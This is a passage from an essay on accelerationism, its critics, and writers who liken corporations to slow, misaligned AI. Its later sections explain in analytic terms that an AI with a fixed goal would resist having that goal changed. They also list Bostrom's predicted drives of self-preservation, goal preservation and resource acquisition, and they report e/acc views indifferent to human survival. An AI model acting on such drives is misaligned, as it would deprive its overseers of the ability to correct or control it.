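Some younger bloggers drew that conclusion and called their position unconditional accelerationism, or U/Acc. Land praised them in 2017 as "brilliant young thinkers", although their argument counts against his politics. Oskar Wielgosz, who studies French philosophy, discusses Edmund Berger and Matt Colquhoun (who blogs as Xenogothic) as two of its theorists. He finds the kinds of accelerationism hard to tell apart because they all developed on blogs and Twitter.

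Berger sets out the reasoning in Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). He begins with Marx's formula for capital, M–C–M′. A merchant turns money (M) into goods (C) and sells them for more money (M′), which buys the next lot of goods. Berger treats this as positive feedback and argues that it spreads from trade into technology, culture and politics, making society more and more complex. Eventually nobody can keep track of society, which they would have to do to steer it.

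To show why, he uses the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, as recounted by the sociologist Andrew Pickering. Ashby built homeostats, electrical devices that kept changing their settings until they reached a stable state. Each had 25 possible states, and he wired them together so that each disturbed the others. Four of them have 25⁴ possible combinations, about 390,000, and they settled in a couple of seconds. A hundred would have 25¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³⁹, and could run for far longer than the age of the universe without reaching a stable one. Berger concludes that a government could stabilize a modern economy only by removing most of its variety, which would mean restricting trade, travel and invention.

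The calculation assumes that every device disturbs every other. If the hundred devices could settle one at a time, they would need only a hundred short searches. Governments often take advantage of being able to solve problems separately. For example, they took lead out of petrol without first working out a stable arrangement for the whole economy.

Berger rejects "praxis" only in the sense of a mass movement trying to direct events. He thinks individuals can still trade beyond the reach of the state, or leave. Colquhoun, in Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, similarly explains "anti-praxis" as practice outside institutions. Berger expects companies to get smaller too, because large ones can't keep up with complexity. So far, AI has instead moved toward larger ventures. Lê mentions Stargate, which involves OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX and aims to invest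 up to $500 billion by 2029.

A commenter on the essay asked why anyone would care about acceleration if it didn't connect with "our all-too-human interests and motivations". Even if Berger's argument is right about steering, it gives no reason to welcome acceleration.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. Verdon recalls that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruism and AI safety, in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*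 (2023).

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in July, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use up that energy well. They take this to mean that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more energy. In their account, life is one way to capture it, and intelligence is a faster one because it finds patterns that lead to new resources. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for those resources, which markets direct to the most useful of them. They write that capitalism "is hence a form of intelligence", and credit Land in a note with emphasizing the same idea. They want to speed capitalism toward its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

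The physics is real, but much less follows from it. The theorem that they cite compares a process with the same process in reverse. If a system gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(Q/kT)

where k is a constant of nature. The more heat a change gives off, the less likely it is to undo itself, which is why ash doesn't turn back into a log. But the equation doesn't rank a future full of thinking machines above one full of forest fires, which also turn stored energy into heat very efficiently.

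Beff and bayeslord use a theorem from genetics to argue for free markets. Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose that half of an economy consists of companies growing by 10 percent a year and the other half of companies that aren't growing. Average growth is 5 percent, and it climbs by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year as the fast growers become a larger share of the total. If every company grew by 5 percent, the average would stay at 5 percent. Beff and bayeslord infer that regulators who reduce variety slow down progress. But fitness here means only growth, so a company that grows by getting its customers addicted, which is how Plant and Land thought the consumer economy worked, would count as very fit.

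What the universe favors also differs from what people ought to want. Effective accelerationists aim to follow the "will of the universe". One reader answered this with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the nitrogen in her body could feed younger living things.

The founders don't promise that humans will benefit. They write that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Beff, who considers himself a post-humanist, wants consciousness to continue and thinks it must move into other materials to reach the stars. The notes argue on thermodynamic grounds that unconscious machines will lose out to conscious ones, but don't explain how being conscious would help a machine get energy.

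A defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Beff's reason for not expecting AI to kill everyone is that a world with less consciousness would have less value. That is a reason to hope AI won't kill everyone, but it doesn't make that outcome less likely. The same defender thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets align AI on their own, which e/acc does need them to do.

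### "It serves us"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) took that belief about markets to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He combines technology with markets to get what he calls, after Land, "the techno-capital machine". In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend on new things, and companies need more workers and machines to make those things. Land had written that the same loop's "only purpose is itself", whereas Andreessen writes that it "serves us".

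Andreessen reverses the judgment for economic reasons. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that even someone who is better than you at everything can gain by trading with you, since they can't spend the same hour on two jobs. Andreessen infers that people will have jobs no matter how good machines become. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest.

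Nordhaus measured an economy in which people did the work and bought the products, so his figure isn't enough to determine what would happen in one where they didn't. Ricardo's theory shows that a worker will have something to trade, but not how much the worker will be paid for it. If a machine can do somebody's job for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work.

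Andreessen wants a future with many more people. He thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion and keep growing as humans settle other planets. He rejects a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals", and he insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. He accepts the complaint that machines take choices away from people, calling it "undoubtedly true", but he thinks the freedom that abundance brings more than makes up for it.

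Andreessen also disagrees with Land about inevitability. His manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is open. But he agrees with Land that the market drives acceleration, acting as an intelligence and feeding on its own output. He also opposes many of the same things. His list of bad ideas includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, most of which Land would have put under the Human Security System.

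At the end Andreessen names his "patron saints", among them Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, although none of the three had said that the machine would go on working for people. Other effective accelerationists agreed with Andreessen that it would. In a reply to critics that appears in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), the investor Garry Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and said that the movement wanted "as much human abundance as possible". Colquhoun was amused, having thought from the start that e/acc was accelerationism for centrists. Noys sees the conscious corporations that Gibson warned about in his novels being turned from a dystopia into a promise.

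### Land's late fame

When Prospect wrote about Land in 2017, he had none of the access to powerful people that Yarvin reportedly had. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) called him the sharpest thinker of accelerationism and looked for a way to take him seriously without giving up on human agency. In late 2025, the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson that Land's ideas were huge in Silicon Valley and that people there were using AI to summon demons. In October 2025, two partners at a16z, Andreessen's investment company, discussed Land with the chief technology officer of its crypto arm in *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025). The company billed him as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

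Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in Silicon Valley and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He said that people who think his ideas spread there have it backwards: "That stuff is coming back to us." Thirty years on, and after writing more restrained essays, he has returned to the idea of an invasion from the future. He now speaks of a "directed historical process", an idea traditionally called providence.

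A more ordinary reason to think that Land isn't the source is that engineers adopted neural networks because they worked, and investors paid for them because they expected a profit. Both would probably have done the same without his writing. He can fairly claim to have backed the right kind of AI, and he told Compact that nobody knows what is going on inside a large language model. But he also admitted that Trump's return to office had made him rethink his views. The neoreactionaries had given up on elections, but this one brought people with similar views close to power.

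Land first met Yarvin at a party in San Francisco, which Wikipedia's article on Land dates to February 2026. VICE reports that Palladium's founder hosted it, that the mansion reportedly belonged to the head of the AI image company Midjourney, and that the singer Grimes came to talk to Land. He told the guests that he still wanted a world of tiny states but that nobody expected one soon. The New Yorker profiled him the same month. The credit that Andreessen and the founders of e/acc gave him in their own texts is better evidence of his influence than this celebrity.

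Lê wrote most of *Unknown Lands* in 2017–18, before the fame. The Paris End, a newsletter that covered the book's launch, calls it the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas. In his Aeon essay of June 2026, Lê argues that Silicon Valley has misunderstood Land as badly as the terrorists have. He says that since the late 1980s Land has had one target, the human narcissism that puts our values at the center of reality, and that Land welcomes machines because they deflate it.

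If Lê is right, a version of accelerationism in which capital benefits everyone lacks what Land valued in accelerationism. That needn't trouble Andreessen, because Land's reasons for liking markets don't affect whether markets serve people.

### Who survives, who benefits, who cares

| | Do they expect humans to survive? | Do they expect humans to benefit? | Do they care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Not for long; humanity is a "temporary host" | No | No |
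| Berger | He doesn't say | Perhaps as individuals, once states and large companies lose their grip | About freedom from states and monopolies more than about humanity |
| Beff and bayeslord | Perhaps, but intelligence has to leave biology behind to spread | They promise growth for civilization, not for humans | About consciousness, whatever it runs on |
| Andreessen | Yes, in the tens of billions | Yes, through cheaper goods and higher wages | Yes |

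## Critics who deny that capital can escape its human parts

Land and the founders of e/acc both think capital can outgrow the people it now depends on. Several of Land's closest readers thought it couldn't, because capital needs workers, customers, families and governments in ways Land had left out. Fisher had been a member of the CCRU, and Brassier had helped edit *Fanged Noumena*. Both spoke in London in 2010, along with Noys, Srnicek and Williams, at what Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) describes as the first public event about accelerationism.

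### Production without people

Fisher had made one of his main charges the year before, in *Post-Apocalypse Now* (2009), a conference talk about disaster films. He noticed that hardly anybody buys or sells anything in *Terminator Salvation*, where machines hunt the last humans across a ruined Earth. Land's future also lacks buyers, since its factories make products "for which there is no possible consumer". Fisher concluded that Land had described "Capital's own fantasy about itself", the belief that production would have no limits if people stopped getting in the way. A factory owner has a small version of this fantasy when he dreams of paying no wages and forgets that his customers buy his products with wages from other factories.

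Noys made the same charge, with more economic history, in a chapter of *Dark Trajectories* (2013), a collection by Bryant, Moreno and colleagues. He argues that accelerationists mistake capitalism's "own idealized image" for the way it works. In that image, a market is a natural force that runs by itself once governments leave it alone. Noys cites Michel Foucault's lectures of 1978–79 on the German economists whose ideas shaped West Germany after the war. They thought that competition does not arise naturally, and that a government has to construct it and keep intervening to maintain it. He also cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that states helped to turn land, labor and money into things people could buy and sell. If that is right, removing the state would weaken the market Land relies on.

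Land borrowed some of his picture of markets from the historian Fernand Braudel, who treated markets and capitalism as opposites. Braudel's markets were local places where buyers and sellers met face to face, and his capitalists were the distant speculators who dominated them. Noys points out in *Malign Velocities* that Land kept the opposition but gave the market all the speculators' traits, making it vast, opaque and beyond anyone's control.

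The same book questions how much machines have replaced workers. In the 1970s, radical black workers in Detroit's car factories said that much of what their employers called automation was the old practice of running the line faster, in unsafe conditions. Noys sees managers' desire to shed labor as an ordinary part of capitalism, not a sign that capital is about to break free of workers. Managers cut jobs in one place and squeeze more work out of people in another, but they never get rid of labor entirely.

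The case of the Detroit workers is good evidence that a company can pass off harder work as better technology. It doesn't show that real automation fails, and car plants later installed robots that weld and paint with few people nearby.

### The human face

Fisher admired Land even though he disagreed with him. In *Terminator vs Avatar*, his essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, Fisher argues that Land had dropped half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory. He also mocks academic Marxists who write papers about antagonism and then go "off to the pub", and praises Land for taking theory seriously enough to be damaged by it (quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land*, 2013).

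The missing half is reterritorialization, Deleuze and Guattari's word for the way capitalism ties people down again, often to something old-fashioned. In e-flux, Williams gives the example of the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan deregulated business while recommending Victorian family values. Land treated such ties as leftovers that capital would shed as it matured. Fisher thought capital could not set its human face aside, because without families, nations and familiar faces to contain the disruption, it would stop working as capitalism.

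Lê (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, traces the disagreement to one change Land made to Deleuze and Guattari's theory. They regarded complete deterritorialization as an ideal that capitalism approaches but never reaches, because capitalism can organize production only through the family and the state. Land took that ideal as a description of capitalism itself.

Capital might need families for two reasons. Parents bear and raise the next generation of workers, mostly without pay. Family and nation also comfort people when the local factory closes, which makes them less likely to revolt. Both reasons were sound when Fisher wrote, but they depend on people still mattering to the economy, either as workers or as a threat to it.

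### Faster on the same track

Williams objects that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". In physics, a change of direction counts as acceleration even at constant speed. A train that speeds up along one track will still arrive at the next station on the line. Williams thinks capitalism moves like this, within "capitalist parameters that themselves never waver". The main parameter is that money must bring in more money, and this stays the same however fast capitalism moves.

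He traces the confusion to an old idea of freedom. Land wants capital to be free from interference, which philosophers call negative freedom. Positive freedom is the ability to decide where to go. A driver on an empty road with a locked steering wheel has plenty of negative freedom but very little positive freedom.

Williams and Fisher also thought that Land had been wrong to predict a series of shocks that would break up human society. Williams wrote in 2013 that people had instead got "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" along with political inertia and a damaged climate. Fisher too saw stagnation beneath the apparent novelty. Noys argues that Land's faith in technology's momentum "proved illusory" after the dotcom crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008, although he grants that life under capitalism does feel fast.

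Williams reports a more technical objection from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Digital computers work in separate steps and round off what they measure, while nature is continuous. In a complex system such as the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow until the forecast is useless. Negarestani infers that a process built on computation cannot take off in the way Land imagines. But a machine can take over a job without modeling the world exactly, as long as it does the job more cheaply than a person, who also works from rough estimates.

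### Who is doing the welcoming?

Brassier objects that Land urges his readers to speed up a process that, in Land's theory, people do not control. As Xenogothic explains the theory, capitalism produces the thoughts that people have about it, so nobody can stand outside and judge it. Brassier asks, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" To will something is to choose an aim and act on it, and Land asks people to aim at a state in which nobody is left to choose. This objection does not depend on how fast technology moves. Noys makes a similar point about the cult that grew up around Land, since someone has to be there to report that the self has dissolved.

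Land could reply to Brassier that people sometimes choose to end their own ability to choose, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade. But the soldier acts for a reason he holds while alive, such as saving his friends. Land denies that human reasons have any authority, so he can't appeal to one when he asks humans to welcome their replacement. Brassier's argument therefore counts against welcoming the process but not against predicting it, since the process could happen without human support.

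Brassier also turned Land's own standard against him. In *The Thirst for Annihilation*, Land had written that good taste in philosophy means avoiding "the vulgarity of anthropomorphism". According to Lê, Brassier replied that Land had broken this rule by modeling reality on capitalism, which is a human social arrangement. Brassier looked instead to cosmology, which predicts the end of the solar system regardless of what people do about their economies. Lê partly defends Land by pointing out that Land never saw capitalism as a human process. But Land's critics dispute that view, so he cannot answer them by assuming it.

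### Keeping the machines, changing the direction

Srnicek and Williams built their own program on these criticisms in the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, which they published on the site Critical Legal Thinking in May 2013. They share Land's enthusiasm for technology but reject his view of what drives it. They blame capitalism for the failure of the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that his grandchildren would work three hours a day, and they accuse it of holding technology back with patent wars and endless new versions of the same gadgets.

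The manifesto also attacks much of the left for preferring local assemblies and street protests to anything on the scale of the problem. It calls the platforms it proposes to take over "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". A government might, for instance, take over a supermarket chain's demand-prediction software and use it to plan food supplies. Because Srnicek and Williams do not think technology will do this by itself, they also want a network of left-wing think tanks to work out new economic models, more popular control over the media, and an alliance among people in many kinds of insecure work. Their goal is "collective self-mastery", which is close to the positive freedom that Williams found missing in Land.

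They cite Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's government in Chile set up in the early 1970s to coordinate the economy by computer from a control room. They concede that Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments failed, and attribute this to the politics and technology of the time. Cybersyn ended with the military coup of 1973, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Land could reply that capital is, by his definition, whatever reliably speeds society up, so the manifesto has nothing else to accelerate. He thought Srnicek and Williams could separate their accelerationism from his only by drawing an artificial line between capitalism and technological acceleration.

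The definition is too broad to settle much, since it would also count Soviet planning as capital. Land has a stronger argument if he means that competition for profit keeps technology advancing year after year. The manifesto proposes replacing that competition with better economic models and more experiments. A company that persists with a failing project usually runs out of money, but the manifesto doesn't explain what would make planners abandon one.

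Noys attacks the manifesto from the other direction, arguing in his 2013 Berlin talk *Days of phuture past* that capitalism has "moulded" the technology that Srnicek and Williams want to take over. The software in a warehouse may time every worker's walk between shelves, and if a cooperative bought the building and kept the software, its members would be timed too. The manifesto's defenders could reply that Marx expected machinery to remain useful once it stopped being capital. Which side is right depends on the machine, since a vaccine plant would need fewer changes than the warehouse.

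### If machines could do all the work

If machines could do every job that anybody would pay for, including building and repairing other machines, Noys's argument from labor would fail as a forecast. He could still insist, with Marx, that an economy without wage workers isn't capitalism, but that distinction wouldn't help the people the economy no longer needed.

The lack of human consumers is also less of an obstacle than Fisher supposed, because companies buy from one another. A mining company can sell copper to a chipmaker, the chipmaker can sell chips to a robot manufacturer, and the manufacturer can sell robots to the mining company. If each company keeps finding uses for more of what the others make, their trade can grow without households buying anything.

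Capital that escaped human control might not become the superior intelligence Land describes. Gean Moreno's chapter in *Dark Trajectories* compares capitalism to "grey goo", an imaginary disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume every living thing, leave only slime, and stop when they run out of fuel. Engineers have dismissed the story as a forecast, but Moreno uses it as an allegory of capitalism's consumption of resources. It illustrates that a feedback loop can escape human control without ever becoming intelligent, whereas Land treats the two as one development.

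The argument about the state would still partly hold, because automated companies would need some authority to decide who owns the copper and to enforce their contracts. Noys has shown that capital needs a government, but that government might itself rely on machines, so he has not shown that capital needs people. Families would no longer be needed to supply workers, and would matter to capital only as long as discontented people could still disrupt it.

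Williams's point about direction and Brassier's about willing would hold even then. An economy of machines could follow the rule of profit as blindly as the present one does, and people would find it no easier to find a reason to applaud it. But neither point shows that capital has a human part it can't replace.

The complaint about gadgets has dated more than any of the others. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that make them, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The manifesto described investors as paying for slightly better phones, but they have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers. One part of the complaint has held up better, since a full-time job still takes far more than three hours a day.

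Recent events give more support to Noys and Fisher on what capital needs now. President Trump announced the Stargate data-center venture at the White House in January 2025, and that August his government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, so the industry closest to Land's vision is still tied to the state. AI companies also pay many people to write and grade the examples their models learn from.

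The most popular AI products have a human manner too. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained of losing its warmth that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Fisher would have recognized the human face and the commercial reason for keeping it. But here a machine supplied the face, and the company needed people for their subscriptions.

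## Essays that call corporations slow artificial intelligence

Land's critics argued that capital can't escape human control because it can't do without people. Several essayists, some of them science-fiction writers, accept that capital needs people but think it has escaped anyway. Their example is the corporation, which they think can pursue a goal that nobody who works for it would have chosen. The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs", slow because they think and act through human beings instead of computer chips.

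### Machines of flesh and blood

Wiener made the comparison as early as 1950, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". He counted armies, government offices and corporations as machines, and he worried that they would do exactly what people asked. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story about a monkey's paw that grants wishes, in which a couple wish for £200 and get it as compensation from their son's employer after a factory machine kills him.

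Stross came to the idea through politics. In "Invaders from Mars", a blog post of December 2010, he tried to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing, and concluded that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion". The invaders are corporations, which *Against Corporate Personhood*, an extract from the post, describes as "hive organisms". Their workers come and go, but put the hive's aims before their own while they belong to it. Those aims are growth, profit and the avoidance of pain, by which Stross means lawsuits, prosecutions and falls in the share price. Corporations lobby for trade treaties that let them move to wherever wages and taxes are low, and national politicians then lose control of their own economies. Ireland, for example, was making severe budget cuts when Stross wrote the post, but would not raise its corporation tax for fear that multinationals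 would leave.

On the same day, the socialist writer Peter Frase (2010) replied in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* that the argument is really about capitalism. He quoted Marx's description of the capitalist as capital "personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". On that account, executives don't just take the aliens' bribes but come to see capital's needs as their own. Frase also pointed out that people made these aliens, so the right science-fiction story is a robot takeover.

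Stross had moved to that story by December 2017, when he gave the talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. In the written text, Stross (2017) dates the invention of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844, when a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. In the talk as delivered, he read out an eighteenth-century lawyer's definition of a corporation as many individuals united in one artificial body that never has to die, and asked whether that sounded like a piece of software.

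That month Ted Chiang (2017), who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, made much the same comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, for BuzzFeed. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. He thought technologists found this believable because they already worked for companies that behave that way. A third version, published by Common Dreams (2017) the same month, likened the inventors of the corporate charter to software engineers because both had good intentions.

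### The analogy part by part

In AI research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. In a 2022 passage quoted on the blog ayjay, James Bridle, an artist who writes about technology, gave a fuller description that adds things to seek and avoid, the resources to act, and the legal standing to get an agent's needs met. Bridle thinks this description fits a modern corporation as well as it fits an AI.

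A company may officially exist to brew beer or sell life insurance, but Stross points out that it also has to make a profit, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will buy it. AI safety researchers call this an instrumental goal, one that an agent needs to reach almost any other. Stross compares it to breathing. He also calls Tesla a battery maximizer, after the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other aim. The two comparisons don't match, because mammals have to breathe but don't try to breathe as much as possible.

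*Feeding the Beast*, Dominic Leggett's poster for a 2021 conference on AI and ethics, tries to explain why companies would maximize profit instead of settling for enough. Under limited liability, someone who puts $1,000 into a mining company can lose no more than $1,000, even if its dam bursts and floods a valley, so most shareholders care only about the return. Competition then favors the companies with the highest returns, as in Land's account. Leggett also says that the law obliges managers to put shareholders first, which is an exaggeration. American courts seldom overrule a business decision if the managers acted in good faith, and Stross agrees with the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls the supposed duty to put profit above everything a "lie". Managers still have reason to act as if they had this duty, because shareholders can replace them.

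A company's sensors are its accounts and the prices it pays and charges. A supermarket chain learns from its sales figures within hours that a town has run out of milk. If one of its suppliers poisons a river and nobody bills for the damage, the chain's accounts don't record it. The supplier's employees may still smell the river, and some of them may care about the pollution.

Those people, and the contracts that commit outsiders to act for the company, are also its actuators, the parts that act on the world. Stross thinks a company keeps people only as long as they do their assigned tasks, and in the spoken version he added that they have to do them more efficiently than software. He thinks even chief executives are replaceable, and cites the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose own company fired him in October 2017 after women accused him of sexual abuse. But the company had served Weinstein's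 wishes for years, and it went bankrupt within six months of firing him.

Companies protect themselves by borrowing, merging and moving into new businesses, as Nokia did after starting as a paper mill. Stross says that the typical large American company lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, mainly because corporations eat one another through takeovers. This image of predators overstates companies' drive to survive, because shareholders often vote for a takeover that makes them richer.

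Legal personhood lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue. Software lacks this status, so although an AI model can draft a contract, a person or a company still has to be the party to it.

The last part of the analogy is resistance to correction. An AI with a fixed goal would have a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because the change would make it less likely to achieve the original one. A company has a similar reason to fight a law that would cut its profits, and it often has the means to do so. Suppose a law would cost a carmaker $100 million and save each of 100 million drivers $2. Together, the drivers would gain twice what the company would lose, but the company will hire lobbyists, while few drivers will write a letter to save $2.

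Stross describes two ways regulators then fail. They have to recruit people who understand an industry, and most of these people come from that industry and may keep helping it. Regulators are also slow. The European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, in 2011, when sites already had other ways of tracking people. But Stross credits regulators with making cars safer, and reminds his audience that seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s.

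### Cigarettes

In the tobacco industry, all these parts worked together. By the end of 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco shares were falling. That December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put their customers' health above every other consideration and to pay for research.

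In 1963 the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". An internal memo from 1969 explained how to compete with the medical evidence: "Doubt is our product." Tobacco companies paid scientists to look for other causes of cancer and lobbied Congress, which in 1965 required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred the states from requiring a stronger one. In 1994 seven tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

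Two people did much to break the defense. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who sorted documents for Brown & Williamson's lawyers, took home copies of thousands of pages, which reached the press in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, then described on television what the company knew. Most of the states sued, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in the early 2020s. The industry kept fighting abroad, where Philip Morris International brought a case against Uruguay in 2010 over the size of the country's health warnings and lost in 2016.

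A group of companies pursued sales even though this killed millions of people, and they resisted correction for more than forty years, which is what the essayists mean by a slow AI. But courts, and people inside the companies who acted against company interests, did eventually correct them.

### The company or its executives

The essays conflate three claims that could be true or false separately: that corporations are agents, that they are misaligned, and that people who fear AI are really afraid of corporations.

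The economist Paul Krugman disputed the first in a reply to Stross, quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010). He saw no hive minds in the companies at the center of the financial crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and AIG, only "kleptocrats run wild" who enriched themselves and often wrecked their companies. One reader of the Futurismic post compared a corporation to a car. The reader argued that nobody blames the car when a drunk driver hits a telephone pole, and that talk of a corporate will gives the people running the company an excuse.

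Krugman is right about Lehman, since an organism bent on survival would hardly have let its managers gamble it away. His explanation fits the tobacco companies less well. They replaced their executives several times between 1954 and 1994, and the new ones kept to the same strategy. Something about the job, its incentives or how people were chosen for it must have outlasted them.

Agency doesn't require a hive mind in any case. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls both organizations and AI systems "non-human goal-directed agents". His earlier work with Philip Pettit explains how a group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three directors will launch a product only if it will sell and they can make it safely:

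| | Will it sell? | Can we make it safely? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and acts on the answers, it launches a product that two of its three members oppose, even though each director reasoned properly and nobody cheated. An outsider trying to predict what this company will do needs to know how the board makes decisions as well as who its members are.

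Leggett goes further and treats the whole capitalist market as the agent. He argues that a market computes, turning supply and demand into an allocation of goods, and that its goal is a return on capital. His view is close to Land's and has the same problem, which is that competition can select for profit without anything having profit as its goal. Unlike a market, a company has a board that can set a target and change it.

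### What profit measures

The forum page of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes a version of economists' standard answer to the charge that companies are misaligned. On this argument, profit is what remains after a company has paid for everything it uses, so it indicates that customers value the product more than the resources that went into it. It is presented with the concessions that profit reflects customers' preferences in proportion to their wealth, and that businesses profited from slavery when it was legal.

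Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* puts the essayists' case better by suggesting that the pursuit of profit may for a long time have been close to improving people's lives without being the same thing. Addictive products, which Plant and Land had put at the center of the consumer economy, can be profitable without making their buyers better off. For decades, for example, cigarette sales looked like evidence that customers were satisfied.

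If that is right, how misaligned a company is depends on its product and the law. Stross notices that real corporations have several aims at once, including whatever their current boss wants. Having several aims makes them less like a paperclip maximizer and makes his claim about them more believable.

Chiang attributes the fault to a lack of insight, which he describes as the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He writes that corporations and doomsday AIs both lack it. The people in charge of a company may have it, but "capitalism doesn't reward them for using it". He wants companies to recognize the consequences of their behavior, without abandoning capitalism. It is hard to see why they would if the market doesn't reward them for it. The lawyer at Brown & Williamson had this insight in 1963, and the company kept selling cigarettes.

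Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) reverses the comparison by likening AI to older institutions. Shoggoths are Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, and AI researchers jokingly use the name for large language models. Following an argument by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the post says that these models condense what people have written, so they belong with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, other huge systems that people built and find alien. It adds that modern life would be impossible without those older systems. Calling a corporation a monster therefore doesn't settle whether to get rid of it.

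### Projection

Chiang thinks technology billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves. He writes that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Stross calls Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind", and Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) explains his point, saying that men like Musk project onto computers their fear of the companies they control only in name.

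Both writers used the comparison to play down the danger from software. Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. Chiang was more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and said the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, would not produce a robot that could scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen. These were fair judgments of the AI of 2017, but they are now badly out of date because AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and companies are competing to sell them.

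A deeper problem with the theory of projection is that why someone believes something doesn't determine whether it is true. (Chiang accepts that the fear is probably sincere.) The fear also didn't begin with billionaires running companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to interfere with a machine whose purpose turned out to be wrong.

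The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the comparison between corporations and AI, and explained the likeness by describing both as optimization processes. Evolution selects relentlessly for offspring, capitalism for money and politics for votes, whatever else people may value. If so many of these processes override everything they don't select for, he argued, there is more reason to expect a powerful AI to do the same.

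Chiang's first two claims therefore weaken his third. If a company full of people with consciences can pursue a goal blindly, a machine with no conscience surely could too. Chiang thinks a truly intelligent AI would question a plan to cover the Earth in strawberries, but an AI could understand that people would object without caring that they do.

Leggett accepts the first two claims and concludes that researchers are wrong to expect the dangerous machine some years from now, because people already live inside it. Bostrom had listed drives that a superintelligence would probably have, including self-preservation, keeping its goals fixed, improving its own thinking and acquiring resources. Leggett finds all of them in the corporate economy, which he says protects itself by buying politicians and thinks faster with every generation of computer chips.

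His poster draws attention to who will own AI models, which matters because even a perfectly obedient AI could do great harm if it obeyed a company like Brown & Williamson. The poster offers no separate evidence about how an AI model would behave.

### No smarter than its best people

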